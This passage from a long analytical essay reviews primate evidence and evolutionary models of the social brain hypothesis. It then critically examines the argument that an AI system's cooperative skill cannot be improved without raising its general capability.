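Reader and colleagues have some evidence of that sort. Their factor correlates with the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, and with how well 18 kinds of primate do on laboratory tests. Apes score highest on average. They infer that high general intelligence evolved at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes.

Group size accounted for only 4% of the factor's variation across 58 species, a result that could easily be chance. Group size also did not predict performance on laboratory tests. Reader and colleagues suggest that having tolerant companions to learn from may matter more than having many companions.

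The scores depend on what primatologists noticed and chose to publish, so they share the main weakness of the deception records. If observers expect more of some species than of others, all five measures will correlate. Reader and colleagues repeated the analysis without great apes and found much the same factor. They also removed most cases that counted towards two measures, except those involving social learning. A report of a monkey learning to use a tool by watching another could therefore count as both social learning and tool use, which may have raised the correlation between them.

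*Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* reports that chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins account for 96% of recorded cases of primate tool use. The high loading for tool use therefore depends mostly on these few lineages, and removing the great apes from the analysis still leaves the capuchins.

The factor's link with laboratory tests is the best reply to worries about biased reports, because experimenters set the problems in those tests. After correcting for shared ancestry, the factor accounts for 23% of the variation in test performance instead of 36%, and the link is only just statistically significant. The laboratory scores come from a 2006 comparison by Deaner and colleagues, which used nine kinds of physical problem and no social ones. They support a general ability to solve non-social problems, but can't show whether social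 skill is part of it.

Correcting for ancestry also weakens the general factor, which then explains 53% of the variation. Deception's loading falls from 0.74 to 0.55. When Reader and colleagues added diet and group size to this corrected analysis, deception partly separated from the general factor and grouped with group size on a second one. They are cautious about this split because it didn't appear in their other analyses. Still, it suggests that two kinds of social ability may behave differently, since learning from companions stayed closely tied to tool use and foraging while deceiving them did not. That would fit van Schaik's version of the cultural hypothesis better than the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis.

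### Differences between individuals

A general factor across species is not direct evidence about how members of one species differ. Herrmann's group studied those differences in *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children* (2010), using 15 of the original tasks. In both children and chimpanzees, scores on spatial tasks formed a separate group. Chimpanzees had one other group, which mixed physical and social tasks, while children had separate physical and social groups. This supports the idea that humans have a separate social ability that chimpanzees lack.

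Burkart and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because the method requires researchers to decide in advance which tasks might belong together, and because scores on some tasks varied too little. For example, chimpanzees nearly always failed the social learning task, so it could hardly distinguish better social learners from worse ones.

William Hopkins and colleagues later gave 13 of the original tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for about half the variation in it, and 86 of the chimpanzees gave similar results two years later. But whether a general factor appeared depended partly on whether the researchers "rotated" the factors, a common step that redistributes the loadings so that each task belongs mainly to one factor. Burkart and colleagues report that Hopkins's rotated results seemed to show no general factor,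 while the unrotated results from the same data showed one. Rotation makes separate groups easier to see by spreading the general factor among them, so it is a poor way to test whether a general factor exists.

Evidence from other animals mostly concerns non-social skills. Mice have a fairly consistent general factor that accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation in most studies, and mice that score higher on it also do better on tests of working memory and reasoning. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) tested for a general factor in cotton-top tamarins, a small monkey species. According to Burkart and colleagues, the study found a general factor in a sample of 22 animals, but only one of its 11 tasks was social.

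The newest study of apes included several social tasks. In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026), Bohn, Völter and colleagues gave six tasks to 48 apes of four species over a year and a half, and combined the results with the same animals' scores on other tasks. Scores on the non-social tasks correlated substantially with one another, but scores on the social tasks correlated neither with those nor with each other.

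This result fits neither view well. If social skill were part of general intelligence, the social scores should correlate with the rest, and if apes had a single module for social problems, the social scores should at least correlate with one another. Following a gaze and understanding a gesture may simply be separate skills in apes, which would make "social intelligence" a misleading label for them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, Bohn suggests looking for ways to divide up ape cognition other than those devised for humans.

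Noisy tests could also hide a real correlation between abilities. The Brighter Side of News' *Great apes show mental differences that do not follow human rules* reports that the tasks' reliability, meaning how consistently they measure an individual, ranged from very low to acceptable. The expected correlation between two tests is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two tests measure the same ability but each has a reliability of 0.3, the expected correlation is only 0.3, which can easily look like no relationship in a sample of 48. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, an earlier study by the same group, found that apes' abilities were correlated, so the 2026 result needs repeating with more reliable social tasks.

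### A general factor across species, separate skills within them

Burkart and colleagues write *g* for the general factor in differences among individuals of one species and *G* for the general factor in differences among species. Neither implies the other. The invented scores below show how a strong *G* can exist without any *g*. Each pair gives one individual's physical score and then its social score.

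| Species | Four individuals | Species average |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 3) | (2, 2) |
| B | (5, 5), (5, 7), (7, 5), (7, 7) | (6, 6) |
| C | (9, 9), (9, 11), (11, 9), (11, 11) | (10, 10) |

Physical and social scores could have a correlation of 0 among individuals within each species but a correlation of 1 across the species averages. This could happen if larger brains improve everything a species does, while members of the same species differ in physical and social skills because of separate genes or experiences. Conversely, individuals could differ in general ability within every species while the species specialise in different things.

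Burkart and colleagues suspect that when researchers find *G* but no *g* in primates, the most likely reason is that they tested too few animals. They also describe how general ability could produce separate skills. An individual can learn a skill through general intelligence and then practise it until it becomes automatic, as people do with algebra. They call such a skill a secondary module because it works like an inborn module but is learned. If individuals practise different things, their scores may not correlate even though they all learn through general intelligence. *Coexistence of general intelligence and specialized modules* (2017), a commentary on their article, supports their view that general and specialized abilities exist side by side and that the distinction between inborn and learned modules is essential.

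The same distinction weakens Herrmann's inference from children. Two-year-olds may do much better than apes on social tasks because evolution gave humans special social skills, or because they have used general learning abilities on the people around them since birth. The second explanation would still have to account for why they hadn't learned as much about the physical world. Perhaps humans are born more interested in people, which would give them more practice without giving them a separate way of reasoning about minds.

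Herrmann's result is also compatible with a general factor across other primates. Suppose a species D averaged 10 on physical tasks and 16 on social ones. Species A, B and C would still lie on the same line, and D would have a social advantage beyond its general ability. Reader and colleagues say their findings don't rule out special social adaptations in humans, because they studied only non-human primates. They suggest that high general intelligence could have made such adaptations more likely.

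The comparisons so far are stronger evidence for a shared ability to solve non-social problems than for any account of where it came from. Group size doesn't predict this ability, which counts against Humphrey's claim unless group size is a very poor measure of social complexity. Van Schaik's explanation, that learning from companions improved learning in general, is still possible, but few studies have tested it directly. The most useful study would extend the orangutan comparison to several pairs of closely related species that differ in how often their young can learn from others, and give them both social and non-social tasks. If van Schaik is right, the species in each pair whose young can learn from others more often should usually do better on both kinds of task.

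## Mathematical models of intelligence evolving through cooperation and competition

Humphrey's ratchet is a verbal argument. It doesn't show that rivals would drive one another to greater intelligence, or that the process would produce a brain as large as a human one. A mathematical model can help with both questions. A researcher specifies the benefits and drawbacks of intelligence for an animal and how offspring inherit it, then calculates what happens over thousands of generations. If intelligence doesn't increase, something is missing from the argument. If it does, the model shows which conditions the increase requires, and a model that uses measurements of the drawbacks can also show how large the increase should be.

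In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, the anthropologist Richard McElreath (2018) compares explaining brain size to explaining why a racing car has its particular engine. Correlating engine size with weight and shape across many cars would tell us little, because the parts of a car constrain one another. It would be better to use physical laws to calculate which combination of parts works best. Brains and bodies also constrain each other, so McElreath thinks models can explain things that regressions on living species can't. But a model shows only that a cause would be enough to produce large brains, and animals might have evolved them some other way.

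### Males who copy one another's tricks

Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, simulated populations of 50 to 150 individuals, about the size of an early human group. Males compete for mates using strategies they invent or copy from one another. Each strategy has a value (how much it helps in a contest) and a complexity (how hard it is to learn), and more valuable strategies tend to be more complex.

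Genes control two features of the brain: learning ability, which is how easily it picks up strategies, and cerebral capacity, which is how many it can hold. Both start at zero. Raising either one lowers an individual's chance of surviving to adulthood, because large brains use more energy and make childbirth more dangerous.

When two males compete, the one who knows more useful strategies is more likely to win:

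probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (A − B))),

where A and B are the total values of the strategies each male knows. An average new strategy is worth 0.5. A male who knows four more average strategies than each of his rivals is therefore 2 points ahead and wins 73% of his contests. Under the default settings, that gives him about 3.5 times as many offspring as a male who wins half of them. The cost of a large brain is much smaller. An individual with the highest possible learning ability and capacity still has 78% of the chance of reaching adulthood that an individual with neither has.

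Intelligence then evolves in three phases.

1. *Dormant phase.* Males occasionally invent strategies, but nobody copies them. Copying takes both learning ability and capacity, so a mutation that provides only one of them is a pure cost. Evolution has to wait until chance keeps one harmful mutation in the population long enough for the other to appear. With realistic settings, this takes between 5,000 and 25,000 generations.
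2. *Cognitive explosion.* Once some males can copy, any further improvement lets them learn more strategies, win more contests and father more offspring. Learning ability, capacity and the number of strategies in circulation all rise quickly, and reach substantial levels within 5,000 to 10,000 generations.
3. *Saturation.* The survival costs of a large brain stop further increases.

Gavrilets and Vose conclude that substantial cognitive abilities can evolve in 10,000 to 20,000 generations, although their ranges for the first two phases add up to between 10,000 and 35,000. At 23 years per generation, the stated range is 230,000 to 460,000 years. This speed fits some descriptions of the fossil record better than others. Gavrilets and Vose say that the human brain underwent runaway growth over a couple of hundred thousand years, whereas González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the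 human brain size evolve?*, describe it as tripling in size over the last 4 million years.

The runaway depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that only differences between males matter. A strategy that both contestants know gives neither an advantage, but a male who lacks it loses to one who has it. Males therefore gain from learning more however much the others know, as in Humphrey's ratchet. The second assumption is that winning contests brings many more offspring. When Gavrilets and Vose reduced the number of females that a male who wins every contest can fertilise from 20 to 5, average capacity fell from 57.0 to 47.5, out of a possible 64, so the runaway happens even when the rewards are less extreme.

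They also assume that every strategy is useful and that males copy without errors. They expect harmful strategies or copying errors to slow the process, and preferential copying of successful males to speed it up.

Two of the results fit the Machiavellian hypothesis less well. Strategies in the simulations became simpler over time, because simple ones are easier to learn and so spread faster, whereas the hypothesis is supposed to explain increasingly sophisticated strategies. Capacity also rose to about the maximum the researchers allowed, so the model can't predict how large a brain would become.

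The equations don't specifically describe scheming either. A strategy is something males learn from one another that helps them win mates, so it could be a way of deceiving a rival or of making better spears. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which presents a competing model, says that Gavrilets and Vose's could equally be viewed as a model of culture. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* similarly says that the skill could be any that is mentally demanding, requires accurate social learning and improves reproduction. Gavrilets and Vose's model therefore supports the view that intelligence evolved through learning from companions about as well as the view that it evolved through outwitting them.

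### Small networks that play two games

Humphrey left open whether the benefits of cooperating well could drive a ratchet. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, tested this using two games in which simulated individuals repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with a partner. In the tables, the first number in each cell is the player's own score and the second is the partner's.

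In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, cooperating benefits only the partner.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| Player defects | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

These scores assume that each player starts with 2 points, and that a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 5. If Ann cooperates and Ben defects, Ann ends up with 2 − 1 = 1 and Ben with 2 + 5 = 7. Ben would have had 6 if he had cooperated too. If Ann defects, Ben gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Each player therefore gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 2 each instead of the 6 each they would get if both cooperated.

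In the *Snowdrift game*, cooperating benefits both players. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two people whose car is stuck behind a snowdrift. Each can get out and shovel, or stay in the car and hope the other does.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Player defects | 8, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here everyone starts with 1 point, getting home is worth 7, and clearing the road takes 6 points, which the players split if both shovel. If Ann shovels alone, she gets 1 + 7 − 6 = 2, while Ben stays in the car and gets 1 + 7 = 8. Ann would do better if Ben helped, but shovelling alone is still better than the 1 point she would get if nobody did it. If Ben shovels, though, she does better by staying in the car, so each player's best move is the opposite of the partner's.

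If players meet only once, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma should disappear. In the Snowdrift game it settles where cooperating and defecting pay equally. If a proportion *x* of a large population cooperates, that happens when

5*x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 8*x* + 1(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 0.25. In the simulated populations of 50 individuals it is 0.23, because nobody plays against themselves.

When the same players meet repeatedly, they can respond to their partners' earlier moves. The simplest way is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. Over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two tit-for-tat players get 60 points each. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 7 points in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 25.

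### Why a strategy needs a bigger network

In McNally and colleagues' model, a small artificial neural network makes each individual's decisions. It takes both players' scores from the previous round and outputs a probability of cooperating. Between input and output, it has up to 10 "cognitive" nodes, which do calculations, and up to 10 "context" nodes, which provide memory by each storing the last state of a cognitive node. McNally and colleagues measure intelligence as the total number of cognitive and context nodes. They say that this measures how complex an individual's behaviour could be, not how wise it is.

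A network with no cognitive nodes repeats its opening move forever. One cognitive node is enough for tit-for-tat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores 6 or 7 if the partner cooperated and 1 or 2 if not, so the node only has to check whether the player's last score was above 4.

Another good strategy, Pavlov, repeats the last move if it scored well and changes it otherwise. It cooperates after scores of 6–6 and 2–2, and defects after 7–1 and 1–7. A single node without memory can't do this, because it only compares a weighted sum of the two scores with a threshold. The scores 6–6 and 2–2 average to 4–4, as do 7–1 and 1–7, so no choice of weights and threshold can separate the first pair from the second. Pavlov therefore needs a second node or some memory.

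In each generation, every individual plays all the others. Its fitness is its average score per round minus a penalty that depends on the number of nodes in its network. Fitter individuals are more likely to have offspring, which inherit the network with random changes that can add or remove nodes. McNally and colleagues ran this for 50,000 generations, ten times for each game. In every generation they measured the covariance between fitness and number of nodes, which is positive when individuals with larger networks tend to do better even after the penalty.

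Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level expected from a single meeting. This happened as cooperation increased from zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and at levels just above 23% in the Snowdrift game. An individual benefits from telling partners apart only if those partners behave differently. If everyone defects, a small network that also defects does just as well. If nearly everyone cooperates, individuals that always cooperate do well and avoid the fitness penalty for extra nodes. They become common, defectors or more selfish conditional players then exploit them, and cooperation falls again. The populations went through cycles of this kind.

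McNally and colleagues also found signs of a ratchet. In the Snowdrift game, selection for larger networks was stronger when more individuals played something like tit-for-tat or Pavlov (correlations of 0.20 and 0.24). In the Prisoner's Dilemma this held only when at least half of moves were cooperative (0.55 and 0.32). As strategies became more complex, other complex strategies evolved to beat them. For example, some networks cooperated at first and then switched to defecting, while others stopped cooperating with partners they recognised as always defecting. This resembles the later model of deceivers among cooperators by two of the same researchers, except that in this model the players can become more intelligent.

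The correlations are evidence of pressure towards larger networks, but the pressure comes and goes with the cycles in cooperation. They don't show the continued growth over generations that the researchers' phrase "arms race" suggests.

Larger networks also didn't make populations more cooperative overall. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation was less common when average intelligence was higher (a correlation of −0.23). In the Snowdrift game, the correlation was practically zero (0.009) and was statistically significant only because the comparison covered hundreds of thousands of generations. In both games, intelligence made cooperation more variable, with higher peaks and deeper collapses.

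The model may help explain why, as McNally and colleagues note, the most cooperative species tend to be either very simple, such as microbes and social insects, or very clever. Close relatives can evolve to help one another unconditionally, which takes little thought, but animals that cooperate with non-relatives have to be more careful about whom they help.

### A brain with an energy budget

In both simulations, the researchers chose the fitness penalty for intelligence and measured intelligence in ways that can't be compared with the size of a real brain. The simulations therefore can't show whether social life would produce a brain of 1.3 kilograms, about the size of an adult woman's. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, instead based their model on measurements of how much energy brains use. It follows a population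 of females whose bodies consist of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else.

1. A female's energy supply depends on her body size and on how good she is at getting energy from her surroundings.
2. She first uses energy to maintain the tissues she has. The rest goes into growth, and her genes determine how much each tissue gets at each age. A kilogram of brain costs about ten times as much to maintain as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. At the rate the model uses, a human-sized brain needs about 260 kilocalories a day.
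3. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills for getting energy. An adult has about 3.1 terabytes of skill per kilogram of brain.
4. More skill brings in more energy, which can pay for more growth.

The researchers then look for a growth pattern such that no rare mutant with a different pattern would have more offspring over its lifetime.

Females get energy by solving four types of problem: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against a rival, and with a partner against another pair. The chance of success is

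*c* / (*c* + *d*),

where *c* is competence and *d* is difficulty. In the version of the model that fits humans best, competence is e^(0.6 × skill), and two partners have the skill of their geometric mean (the square root of one skill times the other). The difficulty of a natural problem is fixed at 1.15. The difficulty of a contest is the competence of the other side, so it rises as rivals become more skilled.

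In the best-fitting model, an adult has 3.92 terabytes of skill. The table shows her chance of success, ignoring help from her mother, with that much skill and with only 2 terabytes while everyone else still has 3.92.

| Type of problem | Everyone has 3.92 TB | She has 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | 90% | 74% |
| With a partner against nature | 90% | 82% |
| Against one rival | 50% | 24% |
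| With a partner against another pair | 50% | 34% |

González-Forero and Gardner find that cooperation makes brains smaller because a female who saves energy by growing a smaller brain loses 16 percentage points when she works alone, but only 8 when she can rely on a skilled partner. As supporting evidence, they cite naked mole-rats, which are the most specialised cooperative breeders among mole-rats and have the smallest relative brain size.

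Falling behind a rival is much more harmful, so competition rewards skill, but everyone else improves too. If all females increased their skill from 2 to 3.92 terabytes, their success against nature would rise from 74% to 90%, but their success in contests would stay at 50%, and their brains would need almost twice as much energy. Frequent contests therefore leave too little energy to support large brains and bodies. In some simulations, competition between groups set off arms races, but brain size then rose and fell in cycles or collapsed, and females put their energy into early reproduction instead.

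González-Forero and Gardner tried every combination of the four types of problem, in steps of 10%. Human-sized adult brains and bodies evolved when 60% of the problems females faced were ecological (alone against nature), 30% were with a partner against nature, 10% were competition between pairs, and none were competition between individuals. These percentages don't measure how much of brain size each type explains, and cooperation makes the brain smaller in this model. Females that faced only ecological problems evolved brains and bodies of about Neanderthal size, which is larger than ours, and adding the social problems brought them down to human size.

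The outcome also depends on how quickly the benefits of learning level off. In the model, human-sized brains evolved only when extra skill kept providing much more energy as young females learned. When the benefits levelled off sooner, even purely ecological problems produced brains only about as large as those of late *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture might keep learning worthwhile, because there is always more to learn from other people. If so, companions would matter a great deal as teachers even though they matter little as rivals. But the model doesn't explicitly include culture, and McElreath calls the connection speculative.

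### How much the tuning matters

The model's agreement with human brain size is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose three independent shares to match two numbers, adult brain size and adult body size. A good match was therefore likely if the model could produce sizes in the right range. The timing of childhood, adolescence and adulthood also matches humans well, but this isn't an independent test, because the researchers had already chosen some parameters to make brain and body growth look human.

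A more serious problem is that González-Forero and Gardner tuned the model with ecological problems alone. They chose how hard skills are to learn and how much skills help so that females facing only ecological problems would grow roughly as humans do. They then kept those values when they added social problems, which gave ecological problems an advantage. In a version tuned with cooperation or competition alone, a moderate amount of social life might produce human-sized brains, and solitary foraging might make them too large or too small. They call their method a reasonable starting point because energy is thought to be the main limit on brain size, and they took the energy costs from measurements. That defends the parts of the model based on energy costs, but not the effects of skill, which are where the social and ecological hypotheses differ.

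The model also leaves out much of what Dunbar thinks makes social life demanding. Females don't have to keep track of relationships or hold a group together, and living in a group can't protect them from predators because their chance of survival is constant. Competition is limited to contests over energy. The result therefore counts against the idea that sharing work or competing for food with others of the same age made human brains large, but it bears much less on the social brain hypothesis as Dunbar states it. McElreath adds that the results have no clear significance for intelligence in other species, because the model covers only humans.

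### Selection on fertility

The 2018 model calculated only the endpoint of evolution. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) modeled the whole path, starting with ancestors about the size of australopithecines, early relatives of humans with brains slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. Under the conditions that produce modern humans in the model, the adult brain evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms.

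The new method separates two ways a trait can evolve. Direct selection acts on a trait if changing it while holding all other traits constant affects the number of offspring. A trait can also evolve without direct selection if genes that affect it also affect a trait under direct selection. In the model, the only trait under direct selection was the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Brain size evolved because it was genetically correlated with having more follicles later in life. When that correlation was removed, brain size didn't evolve.

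The correlation arises as a female grows up. Genes that direct more energy to the brain tend to reduce fertility early in life but increase it later, presumably because a female who puts more energy into her brain as a child has more skill, and therefore more energy, as an adult. Ecological problems and good returns to learning create this link. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore describe the human brain in the model as a by-product of selection for fertility.

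This conclusion follows largely from how the model is set up. Survival is constant and fertility is proportional to the number of follicles, so only the number of follicles can be under direct selection. Selection can still favour a larger brain indirectly, much as a bakery buys a larger oven to bake more bread although its customers pay only for the bread. The brain is therefore not a by-product in the usual sense of a useless side effect. González-Forero's calculations show that, with such indirect effects included, selection initially favoured larger brains at every age. If the model let intelligence improve survival, for example by helping a female keep allies who protect her, brain size could come under direct selection too.

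The 2024 study therefore changes the account of what selection acted on, but the same mixture of problems still produces human-sized brains. It also found that brain size can collapse under this mixture if the ancestors have small bodies, whereas with only ecological problems, large brains evolved even from small-bodied ancestors. González-Forero says the approach shows why human brain size could have evolved but hasn't established why it did.

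González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that the simulated path to modern humans fits the fossil record fairly well. But brains in the line leading to *Homo heidelbergensis* reach their final size within about 1.1 million years of the start, much earlier than in the fossil record, and brains in the line leading to *Homo habilis* fluctuate between 400 and almost 1,000 grams. The model also implies that early human species got most of their energy by cooperating and later ones by working alone. They say this seems to contrast with observation, since cooperative feeding varies among chimpanzees, and they know of no data on how extinct species divided their time.

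### Why the models disagree

| | Gavrilets and Vose | McNally and colleagues | González-Forero and Gardner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who interacts | Males competing for mates | Pairs playing a repeated game | Females getting energy |
| Measure of intelligence | Learning ability, and how many strategies a brain can hold | Number of nodes in a network | Brain mass and amount of skill |
| Cost of intelligence | Lower survival, at a rate the researchers chose | Lower fitness, at a rate the researchers chose | Energy, mostly from measurements |
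| Non-social uses of intelligence | None | None | Getting energy alone |
| Result | Runaway growth after a long wait | Strongest selection for intelligence as cooperation spreads | Human-sized brains with mostly ecological problems |

Gavrilets and Vose's model shows that social competition can select for greater intelligence, and McNally and colleagues' model shows that a mixture of cooperation and exploitation can too. Neither model includes finding food, so any increase in intelligence in them has to come from social interaction. They therefore can't show that social interaction matters more than finding food.

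González-Forero and Gardner's model includes both kinds of problem, but its individuals compete for something different from those in Gavrilets and Vose's, which largely explains the opposite results. In Gavrilets and Vose's simulation, males compete for mates. A successful male can have several times as many offspring while losing at most 22% of his chance of survival, and he doesn't have to get the energy for his brain by winning. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, females compete for the energy that their brains run on. When everyone's brain grows, each brain needs more energy but competing yields no more of it, so the arms race can't continue.

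A model that combined competition for mates with measured energy costs would better test whether rivalry could have produced the human brain. It would need to include both sexes, since Gavrilets and Vose left out competition among females and González-Forero and Gardner left out males. It would also need to tune the effects of skill separately for each hypothesis, then compare the hypotheses on data not used in the tuning, such as how fast the brains of extinct species grew in childhood.

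A single run of the 2018 version took three or four days, which made comparing many models impractical. The 2024 version takes three or four minutes. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose running many versions and keeping those that best explain both fossil brain sizes and patterns of growth. How useful this is for the social hypothesis will depend on whether anyone writes a version in which females have relationships to manage and companions who help them survive.

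## The argument from evolution that cooperative skill in AI is inseparable from general capability

If, as the social brain hypothesis suggests, people became good at mathematics because they needed to deal with one another, perhaps a machine can't get better at dealing with others without also getting better at mathematics. The argument has four steps.

1. General intelligence evolved because social life selected for it.
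2. So the abilities that people use in social life are the same ones they use for everything else.
3. Abilities that go together in evolved brains also go together in trained AI systems.
4. So nobody can improve an AI system's cooperative skill without improving its general capability.

Cooperative skill here means the ability to reach outcomes that benefit all parties when one tries to, and general capability means performance across a wide range of tasks. If step 4 is true, anyone who works on making AI better at cooperating also speeds up general AI progress, whether they want to or not.

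### Who makes the argument

Parts of this argument are easier to find in print than the whole. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, come closest to making the whole argument. They write that primate intelligence scaled with the size of social groups and "not habitat difficulty", citing only Dunbar's 1998 paper. They add that language models, which learn by predicting human text, inherit social intelligence "in externalized form". They conclude that "if intelligence is inherently social", the way to more powerful AI is to build richer societies of agents, not one giant mind.

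The claim about primates goes well beyond the evidence, since group size mostly failed to predict either whole-brain size or the general factor across species. The conclusion also differs from step 4 because it concerns what a group can do. A company can become more capable by organising its staff better, even if no employee learns anything.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes the same point about people. In the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he argues that human brains grew when people formed societies, but also that individual humans are "not very smart" and only groups of them can transplant organs or reach the moon. If he is right about groups, cooperation gives them abilities that their members lack, and they can gain these abilities without their members becoming any smarter.

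Other sources only imply the link. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk by Agüera y Arcas connects cooperation among learning agents to the relationship between troop size and brain size in social animals. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) says the uniquely human parts of intelligence emerge in social contexts, and *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) cites the social brain hypothesis as background to its discussion of cooperation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers how AI might go from human-level to superhuman ability, is more cautious, treating coordination among many agents as a plausible route but calling it an open question how much, if anything, identical language models gain from working as a group.

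### What AI researchers take from the hypotheses

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind have used the evolutionary hypotheses mainly for a practical purpose, to find enough problems for a learning system to learn from. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) imagine someone alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, after which there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places white stones, the result is Go, which has occupied millions of people for thousands of years. Whenever one player improves, the other faces a new problem. Leibo and colleagues call a sequence of problems that arises this way an autocurriculum.

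Cooperation can also create new problems as people solve old ones. People who share a pasture have to stop one another from overgrazing it, so they may hire watchmen, and then they need someone to check that the watchmen do their job.

Leibo and colleagues cite Humphrey, Byrne, and Dunbar and Shultz for "one theory" of human intelligence, in which people needed to manipulate others to climb a dominance hierarchy. That is a narrow reading of Humphrey, who thought the chief role of intellect was to hold society together. Leibo and colleagues write that interaction among agents drove innovation and "perhaps" intelligence, so research that copies only individual abilities such as memory and planning "is likely incomplete". They point out that autocurricula can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and that other animals have autocurricula too. They suggest that humans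 escaped these cycles because a long cultural memory let them keep old solutions and build on them. If so, social selection alone would not explain human intelligence, which weakens step 1.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, argue that AI developers will run short of new data and that interaction among agents could supply it. They take one mechanism for this from the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. Lasting relationships reward returning favours, which creates opportunities for strategic cheating, then for catching cheats, then for evading detection. In animals, the energy and space that brains need limit this process. In their view, language loosened the limit because it let people spread knowledge among many individuals.

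Both papers therefore treat social life as a way to make AI more capable, but neither argues that cooperative skill and general capability can't be separated.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) seem to lean against step 2 in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which sets out a research programme on cooperation. They hold that cooperation "requires distinct kinds of social intelligence and skills", which they sort into understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. They also say that humans evolved "an increasingly general cooperative intelligence", but by this they mean an ability to solve many kinds of cooperation problem, from personal disputes to arms control, and such an ability need not help with chemistry.

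They assert, but don't test, that the skills are distinct, and even distinct skills can be hard to separate. Swimming and running are different skills, but anything that strengthens the heart improves both.

### Astronomers don't need horoscopes

The evidence for step 1 is mixed at best, as the comparisons of brains and of test scores showed. But even if step 1 were certain, step 2 wouldn't follow.

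People might have become intelligent because they had to deal with one another, and still use largely separate skills for negotiating and for geometry today. Similarly, astronomy grew partly out of the wish to cast horoscopes, but nobody has to learn astrology to become an astronomer now. In one version of the hypothesis, social life produced a module for social problems. That version supports the opposite of step 2, and it fits well with the children's lead over chimpanzees, which was mainly on social problems.

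Researchers can only find out whether two abilities are the same by testing the same individuals on both, or by improving one and seeing what happens to the other. Such tests would show whether social skill and general intelligence go together, and so whether step 2 is true, regardless of how the two evolved. The social brain hypothesis is a reason to look for a connection between them, but very little evidence that one exists.

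Step 1 also covers every kind of social selection, whereas step 4 is about cooperation. Humphrey's ratchet is driven by animals outwitting one another. If it produced general intelligence, then general intelligence might be tied most closely to skill at outwitting others and only loosely to skill at helping them.

### From brains to trained networks

Step 3 holds only if training links abilities the way evolution did. Evolution linked them for at least two reasons. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so an animal that can use the same tissue for several purposes needs less food. One gene also often affects several traits, so selection for one trait can change another, as happened to brain size in González-Forero's model.

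Developers have more freedom than evolution. Large networks need a lot of computing power, as large brains need a lot of energy, but a company can train one model to negotiate and another to do chemistry, while no animal can grow a second brain. Even in animals, energy limits do not clearly favor general intelligence, since a small module for social problems might use less energy than a general ability to reason.

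The counterpart of shared genes in a neural network is shared weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. A developer trains the network by repeatedly changing the weights a little in whatever direction reduces its errors fastest. The gradient *g* of a task lists how steeply the error on that task rises as each weight increases. If the developer takes a small step of size η to reduce the error on task A, the error on task B changes by approximately

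−η × (*g*ᴬ · *g*ᴮ),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the results. Take a network with only two weights, a step of 0.01 and a cooperation task with gradient (3, 1). The step reduces the error on that task by 0.10. Its effect on another task, such as arithmetic, depends on the gradient of the other task.

| Gradient of the other task | *g*ᴬ · *g*ᴮ | Change in its error |
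|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8 | −0.08 |
| (1, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | +0.02 |

Training a network to cooperate can therefore improve its arithmetic, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the network, the tasks and the stage of training. Developers can measure the overlap between the tasks and change it, for example by adding data that holds arithmetic performance steady. This shows that an answer for brains can't simply be applied to AI, but it doesn't show that cooperation and general capability are separate in AI, because real networks have billions of weights and related tasks may overlap a great deal.

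Past choices of training problems have already produced very lopsided systems. Dafoe and colleagues point out that many of AI's most famous multi-agent successes came in games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. A system can learn such a game to a superhuman level without ever having a chance to cooperate. But these systems also lacked general capability, so a defender of step 3 can reply that they are irrelevant. The systems that do have broad abilities are language models, which learn from people.

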